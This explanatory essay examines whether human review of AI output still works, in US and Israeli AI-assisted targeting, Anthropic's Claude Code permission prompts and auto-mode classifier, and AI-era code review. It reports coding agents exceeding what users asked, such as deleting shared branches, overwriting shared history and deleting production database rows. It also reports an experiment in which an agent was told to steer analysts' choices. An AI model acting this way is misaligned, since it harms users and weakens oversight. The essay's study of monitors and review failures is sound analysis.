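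US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations in Iran and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to Patricia Brennan, a serving US Air Force officer, in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and an average of about 340 a day over the 38 days. Israel's pace in Gaza was similar. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, or roughly 350 for each day of fighting.

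These rates don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because planners can prepare targets months before a war and many officers can work at once. The number of reviewers is not public. If all of the first day's targets had been checked that day, 50 reviewers working eight-hour shifts would have had 24 minutes for each target, and five would have had less than two and a half minutes.

Figures on Maven suggest the military wanted few people and short checks. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that in exercises 20 soldiers did work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes the aim of sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour. If 20 soldiers shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per object. Neither outlet gives details of the exercises, and the figures don't describe what happened in Iran.

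Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. He added that with AI, work that used to take hours or even days now took seconds. That could give officers more time to think about each target, unless their commanders use the time saved to demand more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

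### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told reporters anonymously that the causes were old intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI.

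The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the wall between the school and the compound to between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as military.

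Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, according to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had helped to cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site.

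There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. An officer who trusted the database was like a benefits clerk who sees the words "undeclared income in May" but not the payslip. Spending longer on the same entry would not have helped, but checking a recent satellite image or the analyst's 2019 note probably would have. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It may catch similar mistakes, but it may also give officers another reason not to check the intelligence themselves.

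One strike can't show how often American officers catch wrong targets, because the targets they rejected are secret and other mistakes may still be unknown. The Pentagon has not released its report, although the officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review.

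### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, the phrase dates from the first version in 2012 and has been central to the American position in talks at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the new version for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as before. The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "operator", but not "appropriate levels".

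The directive calls a weapon *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and prioritize potential targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use, but semi-autonomous ones do not.

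These definitions depend on who selects the target, not on how carefully they do it. If an American officer approved names the way B. says he did, the missile would still count as semi-autonomous, because a person had selected the target. The directive requires people who authorize the use of such weapons to act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, but it sets no minimum time for a decision. It may not cover Maven, because it applies only to weapon systems and Maven proposes targets without firing at them.

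An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, defends the emphasis on judgment. It argues that the phrase "human in the loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that the judgment of the person who authorizes force beforehand is what matters. A 2026 commentary from RUSI similarly proposes moving human judgment to before the fighting, when officers have full information and no time pressure.

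Making judgments in advance might have helped with Lavender's lists, since it is hard to decide in 20 seconds, during a war, whether someone is a militant. But it would not have been enough in Minab, where the United States had classified the site as military years before the war and the classification was out of date by the time of the strike. If officers make their judgments in advance, somebody has to check shortly before the strike that the facts haven't changed.

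## Do software developers check what AI agents ask to do?

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has published a test of how often people catch dangerous commands from a coding agent. It planted one such command in each of 1,053 sessions. People stopped 143 of these commands, and an automated check stopped 937 of them. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default instead of human review.

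### What the prompts ask

A coding agent is a language model that can act on a programmer's computer. When asked to find out why a test fails, it may open files, edit them, install packages and run commands until the test passes, and any of these steps can do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

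To prevent such accidents, Claude Code used to show the user each file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and wait for her to approve or refuse it. These *permission prompts* are a formal review with the user in the loop, and each refusal is an override. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of them in a day.

### Approving prompts, rejecting plans

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic does not explain the difference, and the two figures may cover different groups of users.

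Many users had changed their settings to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allowed any command and another 43 per cent who allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second permission is hardly narrower than the first, since a Python script can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, which means those users had formally removed the review themselves. People who approve everything are probably the first to switch prompts off, so one might have expected those who kept them to refuse more often than before, not less.

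Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them.

Users behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task before starting, and they reject 39 per cent of plans. A plan comes once per task, and users can judge it against what they want built, without working out what a shell command would do. But they may also reject a good plan because they have changed their minds or want to add something. The 39 per cent is therefore an override rate. Nobody has published a catch rate for plans, meaning the share of bad plans that users reject.

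Some evidence also suggests that people are easy to sway at this stage. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farm-advice programme. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers had told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. When they had already stated a preference and the agent argued for the other option, they switched in 60 per cent of cases. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, but people who reject two plans in five may still be taking most of their ideas from the agent.

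### One dangerous command per session

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested its *classifier* on the same commands. The classifier is a second AI model that decides whether to allow an agent's action.

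The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
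| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. This would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, people would have been expected to catch about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, but they caught six. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

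This calculation assumes that the testers would have behaved the same way if a classifier had also been in use. They might have paid less attention, or they might have paid more if they had seen fewer prompts.

It also matters who makes the final decision. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, has an optional mode in which a model approves clearly safe requests and passes the rest to a person. If such a model flagged the same 937 commands and people responded as Anthropic's testers did, they would approve 800 and stop 137, slightly fewer than the testers stopped with no model. People would probably look harder at a rare prompt that a model had singled out, but the arrangement depends on that. Claude Code's classifier instead blocks the command, and the agent then looks for a safer way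 or asks the user for permission.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the planted prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the late ones may have gone mostly to testers who clicked quickly and so saw more prompts. In any case, fatigue from the prompts can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on.

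Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. If they refused about 3 per cent of harmless prompts, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts in general, they did better than guessing, so their review was not completely nominal, although it came close in long sessions. In a separate test in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so its high catch rate does not come from blocking nearly everything.

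### What a developer knows and the classifier doesn't

The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt, and she knows which commands are normal for her project. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many of an agent's real mistakes are dangerous only because the user didn't ask for them. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17 per cent, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which does not obviously authorize overwriting the history of shared code.

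A developer who reads that prompt has an advantage over the classifier because she knows what she meant. Testers doing somebody else's tasks had less of this knowledge to use, so the experiment probably understates what an attentive developer can add. Some of the 52 actions were in the collection only because an Anthropic employee had refused them, which shows that at least some people do read their prompts. In March the company wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. (A production system is the live one that customers use.)

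Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4 per cent for flagged sessions in automatic mode.

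This comparison is much weaker than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, includes an interview with Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto. Kunsman switches from automatic mode to checking each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions simply because those sessions more often involve systems where a serious accident is possible.

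The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of automatic ones, serious harm would turn up in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 automatic ones, reversing the order. Because a model did the grading, any mistake it makes more often in one mode than in the other would distort the comparison further.

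All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent and benefits when it runs longer without interruption. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An independent repetition with developers working in their own code would be stronger evidence than more figures from Anthropic. Still, the difference of 800 to 6 for obviously dangerous commands is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

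### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automatic approval on 24 March as an optional preview for customers on its Team plan. In June, Anthropic extended the option to people who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to its release notes (2026). All Claude Code users could choose it from 10 July.

On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans. Users and administrators who had set a different default could keep it, and anyone can still switch back to manual approval. But new users who change nothing no longer have to approve most of what the agent does, so this is a formal removal of human review for most actions. Claude Code still prompts for approval in some cases, such as before certain commands that would delete critical folders. It also returns to manual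 approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

Enterprise customers and developers who pay for Claude through its programming interface at first had manual approval by default. In August, Anthropic said it planned to change that default within about a month. It has since done so for the main ways of using Claude Code. *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation, says that sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code start in automatic mode from version 2.1.283, and it no longer limits this to particular plans.

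The documentation doesn't give a release date for that version. The change came between late August, when Anthropic's *Changelog* had reached only version 2.1.251, and 20 November, the date Ganglani (2026) gives for version 2.1.330 in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*. Ganglani, a software blogger, warns that teams may have updated without noticing that the agent now runs commands without asking them. An organization's administrators can still set another default or forbid automatic mode.

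On 22 October Anthropic announced that automatic approval would also become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, on the individual and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise customers' administrators before their default changed. The experiment and the graded sessions covered only Claude Code, so they don't show how well people or the classifier catch mistakes in the other apps.

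Some engineers at large customers still manually check actions where they think a mistake would do the most harm. Kai Zhou, who works at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he runs three or four automatic sessions at once but reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health doesn't let the classifier approve messages to other people. Checking only a few chosen actions leaves more time for each than approving every command, though neither engineer reports how many mistakes he catches.

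### Review of the finished code

In the version Anthropic described in March, automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a prior check by a person or the classifier, on the grounds that people can review those edits later. With fewer checks while the agent works, that later review matters more. It usually happens when a developer submits a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared code. A colleague reads the changes, may comment on them, and approves or rejects the request.

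*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this kind of review at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of requests as written by AI.

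Because more people were also submitting code, the total number of requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. Each reviewer had about twice as many requests. The share of requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People left a written comment on 39 per cent of requests before and 21 per cent afterwards. In both periods, people approved about half of all requests without any comment.

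The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had a fixed amount of attention, which now covered a smaller share of the code. Some of the requests approved without comment may have been read carefully, but the increase is what one would expect if reviewers were running out of time.

The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share of requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

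The merge rate, like the approval rate for prompts, doesn't show whether anyone read the code. Reverts are better evidence because they come after the decision. If the lost human reviews had been catching many serious faults, and nothing had replaced those reviews, reverts should have become more common.

There are several possible reasons why they did not. The lost reviews may have caught few serious faults, or the AI reviewers may have caught those faults instead. The faults may also be of a kind that nobody reverts, such as code that works but is hard to change a year later. He and colleagues point out that their data omit defects, incidents and maintainability, and that a growing volume of pull requests can dilute the share of reverts. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. To measure what the reviewers caught, the company would have had to plant faults in pull requests,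 as Anthropic planted commands in prompts.

The study also found evidence that reviewers were still checking AI-written code. Among requests of the same size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than people's requests, although people merged the agents' requests faster.

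*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports signs of thinner review across 224 organizations, many of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of code-change requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for requests with such traces. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for requests with traces of AI, and to 46 per cent for the rest. Some of the rest probably contained AI-written code that left no trace. Reviewers may also comment less per line on longer changes, so the decline alone doesn't show how many faults they now miss.

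Some companies no longer require a person to approve every change. The company that He and colleagues studied began sending some requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the study period. In November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which can approve pull requests by itself where a team's written policy allows it. Anthropic, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reasons that approving every change is "easy to keep up with when people write every line" but that many developers now work with agents. It also warns that the tool may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

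On the team that builds Claude Code, merged requests more than doubled between June and September while the share reverted fell by more than 40 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). These figures have the same weaknesses as those from He and colleagues' company, and Claude's review was only one part of the team's process. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the approval tool in an observe-only mode before requiring its approval. A team could then compare the tool's verdicts with its own reviewers' decisions, but if the reviewers approve most changes without reading them, their agreement with the tool will be weak evidence that its verdicts are sound.

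## Why does review stop working, and what restores it?

Cigna's doctors, the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target and Anthropic's testers did very different work, but similar conditions can lead reviewers in any of these jobs to approve things without checking them. A reviewer may have more cases than she can read, or find so few errors that looking for them seems pointless. Disagreeing may be worse for her than agreeing. She may also have nothing to judge the software by except its own output. Researchers have tested some remedies, but several of the obvious ones are still only proposals.

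### More output for the same reviewers

When software speeds up the work that comes before a review and nobody hires more reviewers, reviewers have less time for each case. At the software company He and colleagues studied, for example, requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Rastogi and colleagues that found people with less time stay closer to what the software suggests. But extra time doesn't guarantee a better check. In the paper's own experiment, 2,784 online workers checked figures presented as AI output against tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on correct ones (55 seconds). After the researchers allowed for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, people who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct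 figures.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that for some tasks no amount of planning will solve the problem of time. They write about British police forces, which hope language models will summarize evidence and draft reports. Older police software produced a score, and an officer could add facts the score left out. A language model writes the whole analysis the officer would have written. To check whether it omitted anything, she has to read the evidence herself, which is the work the model was supposed to save her.

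Suppose a detective needs 40 minutes to read witness statements and 20 minutes to summarize them. If a model writes the summary, she still needs 40 minutes to read the statements, and perhaps five more to compare them with the summary. The police force saves 15 minutes out of 60. If it budgets only the five minutes, it has planned for a nominal review, because she won't have time to read the statements.

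Relins and Birks call it incoherent to expect both the full time savings and real human oversight. That seems right for summaries, but some work is much easier to check than to do. If the model's output includes a claim that a witness mentioned a red car, with the page number, the detective can confirm it in seconds, but she would need longer to confirm that no other witness contradicted him. Their preprint is an argument and doesn't measure how long officers spend on checks or what they miss. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of such models until there is evidence on how they perform in particular police tasks, and prefer single-purpose software where it can do the job.

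Having people approve plans instead of single steps reduces the number of decisions they must make. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single steps, though nobody knows how many bad plans they catch. An approved plan may give false comfort. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do next. A developer who approves a sensible plan to "remove unused files" can still lose work if the agent misjudges which files are unused.

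Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. The reviewer can see how they fit together, and she makes one decision instead of thirty. This works for edits she can undo, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

A reviewer with enough time may still not check, because most checks find nothing. Let *e* again be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and let *d* be the chance that a check reveals the error in a wrong one. Each check costs the reviewer some effort, *c*. Catching an error brings her a personal benefit, *b*, such as praise, a bonus or the satisfaction of having saved someone's rent. She pays c for every check but gains b only when the recommendation is wrong and she notices, so on average checking pays if

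e·d·b > c

Suppose d is 0.8 and catching an error is worth 100 times the effort of a check. Checking is then worth the effort only if e, the error rate, is above 1/80, or 1.25 per cent. When 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the expected benefit of a check is four times Marta's effort. If a new version of the software lowers the error rate to 1 per cent, the expected benefit falls to 80 per cent of her effort, and she would be better off pressing "confirm" without checking.

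The claimant's loss matters in this calculation only if Marta cares about it or someone holds her to account for it. If the harm from wrongly stopping a payment is 1,000 times the effort of a check, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below 0.125 per cent. When the error rate is between 0.125 and 1.25 per cent, the office should want her to check, but she has no reason of her own to do so.

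Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a similar model to argue that better software can lead to worse decisions. In his model, a check always reveals the right answer. Suppose checking takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of a correct decision. If each recommendation has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, the reviewer checks them all and makes no mistakes. If better software lowers that chance to 8 per cent, she checks none of them, and 8 per cent of her decisions are wrong. Results improve again only as the software approaches perfection.

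Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 applications for a software job and judged only whether the applicant was good enough at mathematics. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75, about 85 or more than 99 per cent of the time, and he told them which. The recruiters got feedback on the first twelve applications, which were practice, but not on the remaining 32. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

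Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 per cent AI spent roughly ten seconds more, while those with the 85 per cent AI took about as long as those without AI. Recruiters followed the weaker AI about 53 per cent of the time and the stronger one about 74 per cent. The stronger AI therefore reduced effort compared with the weaker one, but not compared with having no AI. The number of clicks to open parts of an application, another measure of effort, didn't differ significantly between the two AI groups.

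The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Collins (2024), in the critical blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's tables that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the stronger one. The difference between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

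Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time. He also points out that Dell'Acqua described the stronger AI as having made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so the recruiters may have reacted to those words rather than to the percentages. More importantly, recruiters who accepted everything the stronger AI recommended would have been right 85 per cent of the time, so giving them a worse AI to keep them alert would not have been worthwhile. It could be worthwhile only where reviewers know a good deal that isn't available to the software.

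Whether checking pays depends on b and c as well as the error rate, which may explain why recruiters would relax even at an error rate as high as 15 per cent. They charged about $40 an hour on average, so ten extra seconds cost them about 11 cents (c). If Dell'Acqua spread the $20 bonus evenly over the 32 applications that counted, a right decision was worth about 62 cents (b). With d at 0.8, the extra ten seconds would pay only if more than about 22 per cent of recommendations were wrong, which is between the two AIs' error rates.

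That is a rough guess, since the paper doesn't explain how accuracy translated into money. The formula also can't explain why recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong still overruled it about 15 per cent of the time.

When errors are very rare, attention becomes a problem as well as motivation. Gaube and colleagues note that people find it hard to stay vigilant during long periods of passive monitoring. Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command per session, came closer to these conditions than Dell'Acqua's. But it had no comparison group that saw dangerous commands more often, so it can't show how much their rarity contributed to the low catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who seldom do a task themselves also lose the skill to judge it.

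According to the formula, a manager could get people to check more by raising b or by making errors seem more common. Beck and colleagues tried both, without success. They offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 payment, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. Accuracy did not improve, but this was a weak test because someone with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence.

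The researchers also first showed half of the participants three wrong figures and the other half three correct ones. Over the next seven tables, the two groups caught about the same share of errors. Participants may not have noticed the early errors, and the paper doesn't mention anyone pointing them out. Encountering errors without feedback doesn't seem to make people more alert, but being told that they missed three in a row might.

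### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

Clerks in Polish job centres feared trouble with their supervisors if they overrode the software, and Albright argues that judges follow recommendations partly to share the blame. Smaller deterrents can matter too, such as a form that reviewers have to fill in only when they disagree.

Let *k* be the cost of rejecting a recommendation, whether that means writing a justification, getting a second signature or arguing with a manager. Catching an error now brings the reviewer only b − k, and checking pays if

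e·d·(b − k) > c

In the earlier example, if k is half of b, checking becomes worthwhile for the reviewer at an error rate of 2.5 per cent instead of 1.25 per cent. If k is as large as b, the reviewer never gains by checking, however often the software is wrong.

Beck and colleagues tested a mild version of this. Half of their participants could reject a figure with a click, while the others also had to find the right figure in the table and type it in. The second group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures by mistake. They were right slightly more often, 68 per cent of the time compared with 66, though this difference disappeared when the researchers took participants' characteristics into account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people correct AI less when it takes extra effort. The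 experiment supports that claim, but the extra effort also prevented some bad corrections.

Making disagreement easier can therefore raise both the catch rate and the number of false alarms. The false alarms matter more when most recommendations are right. Four of the figures in Beck's last seven tables were wrong, far more than an office would normally tolerate. Suppose a benefits office with a 5 per cent error rate abolishes its override form, and a clerk's catch rate rises from 70 to 80 per cent while her false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent. In 1,000 files, she catches five more errors but overturns 19 more correct recommendations. The office might still accept that, since a wrong suspension does more harm than a wrong payment.

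The benefit of making disagreement easier also depends on what the reviewer knows. The slider that Costello and colleagues gave lenders reduced credit risk only for firms with little public information.

An office could also require a reason for every decision, including approvals. Marta would then have to write something whether or not she had checked the file, so k would no longer count against checking, and the threshold would go back to 1.25 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar for people who oversee AI agents, though they don't test it. At high-stakes moments, the screen would show a question such as what assumption the approval rests on.

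A clerk may paste the same sentence into every approval, as some Cigna doctors reportedly did with the nurses' wording when they denied care. The office could instead ask for something the clerk can find only in the file. If Jonas had to enter the months that the wages in file 4460 covered, he would have to open the payslip, and he might notice that the money was for March and April.

### When the software supplies the only evidence

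Many systems now explain their recommendations in fluent prose, but a reviewer with no other evidence can judge only whether the explanation sounds convincing. Relins and Birks cite 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues, in which language models gave step-by-step reasons that often didn't reflect what had determined their answers. Later work found the same in realistic use. An officer who reads a model's assessment of a suspect can't tell whether the reasons it gives influenced the result.

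Good writing is no guide to accuracy either. Relins and Birks also cite experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and instructions that made language models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared five ways of presenting an algorithm's risk estimates. Online workers each read short profiles of 40 real people. In one part of the study, 1,156 workers estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In the other, 732 estimated the risk that a borrower would default. Some workers saw only the profiles, and others also saw the algorithm's estimate, presented in one of the five ways.

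Green and Chen scored each estimate by squaring its distance from the actual outcome and subtracting the result from 1. If a participant put the risk of default at 40 per cent and the borrower defaulted, the distance was 0.6 and the score was 1 − 0.36, or 0.64. They then placed people's average score under each form of advice on a scale where 0 is the average people achieved alone and 1 is the algorithm's own average.

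| What participants saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0 | 0 |
| Profile and algorithm's estimate | 0.464 | 0.682 |
| Algorithm's estimate after making their own | 0.603 | 0.821 |
| Algorithm's estimate, then the real outcome after each case | 0.011 | 0.327 |
| (Algorithm alone) | 1 | 1 |

People did best when they made their own estimate first and could then revise it. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered the algorithm's estimate was not significantly better than showing the estimate alone. Telling people the real outcome after each case made their estimates worse. After the first case, many began to guess 0 or 100 per cent, presumably because each outcome was either yes or no. They seem to have mistakenly treated a single outcome as proof that a forecast was right or wrong.

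Having people judge a case before they see the algorithm's estimate had a measured benefit, but the experiment doesn't show that it helps them catch errors. Part of the benefit apparently came from learning from the algorithm's estimates on earlier cases, since these participants' initial judgments were already better than those of people who never saw the algorithm. Groups that matched the algorithm more often also generally scored higher. No group could tell how accurate the algorithm was, and every group did worse on average than the algorithm alone.

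Judging first also reduced the effect of race on how people used the advice. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than what people would have guessed on their own, it raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. This gap was about 80 per cent smaller among participants who judged first than among those who saw the estimate straight away.

The experiment with analysts and Claude Code showed that forming an opinion first doesn't protect people from a persuasive system. Judging first also requires the reviewer to do the whole task herself, which is hardly possible at four hundred files a day. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users dislike systems designed to keep them from relying too much on AI.

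Access to the evidence helps, but the reviewer also has to understand it. Beck's participants had the company's table on the same screen as the AI's figure. They caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required applying a rule about which emissions count, although the rules were at the bottom of the screen. Similarly, a benefits clerk who can read a payslip but doesn't know how the law treats late wages would miss the error in file 4460.

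### Do professionals behave like online workers?

Beck's participants and Green and Chen's were ordinary people doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Professionals may be more careful. A review of experiments on AI explanations, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that matched their work. Where such experts did show automation bias, the evidence was much weaker.

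The survey suggests that much of the automation bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. This fits the formula, since an online worker gets little for catching an error and loses money by working slowly.

But a professional's job can create the same incentives, as Cigna's productivity scores did for Debby Day. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Doctors may review more carefully in a study with a handful of interesting cases than on an ordinary day with a hundred. Expertise isn't complete protection even in a study, as the experiment with radiologists showed.

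Reviewers' attitudes to AI also matter. Some of Beck's participants answered questions about AI and automation a week before the task. The sceptics caught more errors than the enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude was more strongly linked to accuracy than any demographic characteristic was. An employer could choose sceptical reviewers, but Beck and colleagues didn't test whether making people more sceptical would improve their work. Someone who distrusts the software in an experiment may also come to trust it after two years of seeing it get things right.

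### Caseload limits, planted errors and audits

Mitchell and colleagues collect about twenty remedies for people who oversee AI agents, many from older research on automation. The remedies include planted errors, audits, compulsory breaks and rotation between tasks. The paper doesn't measure how well any of them would work with AI agents. There also seems to be no published experiment on the caseload limits that the EDPS recommends.

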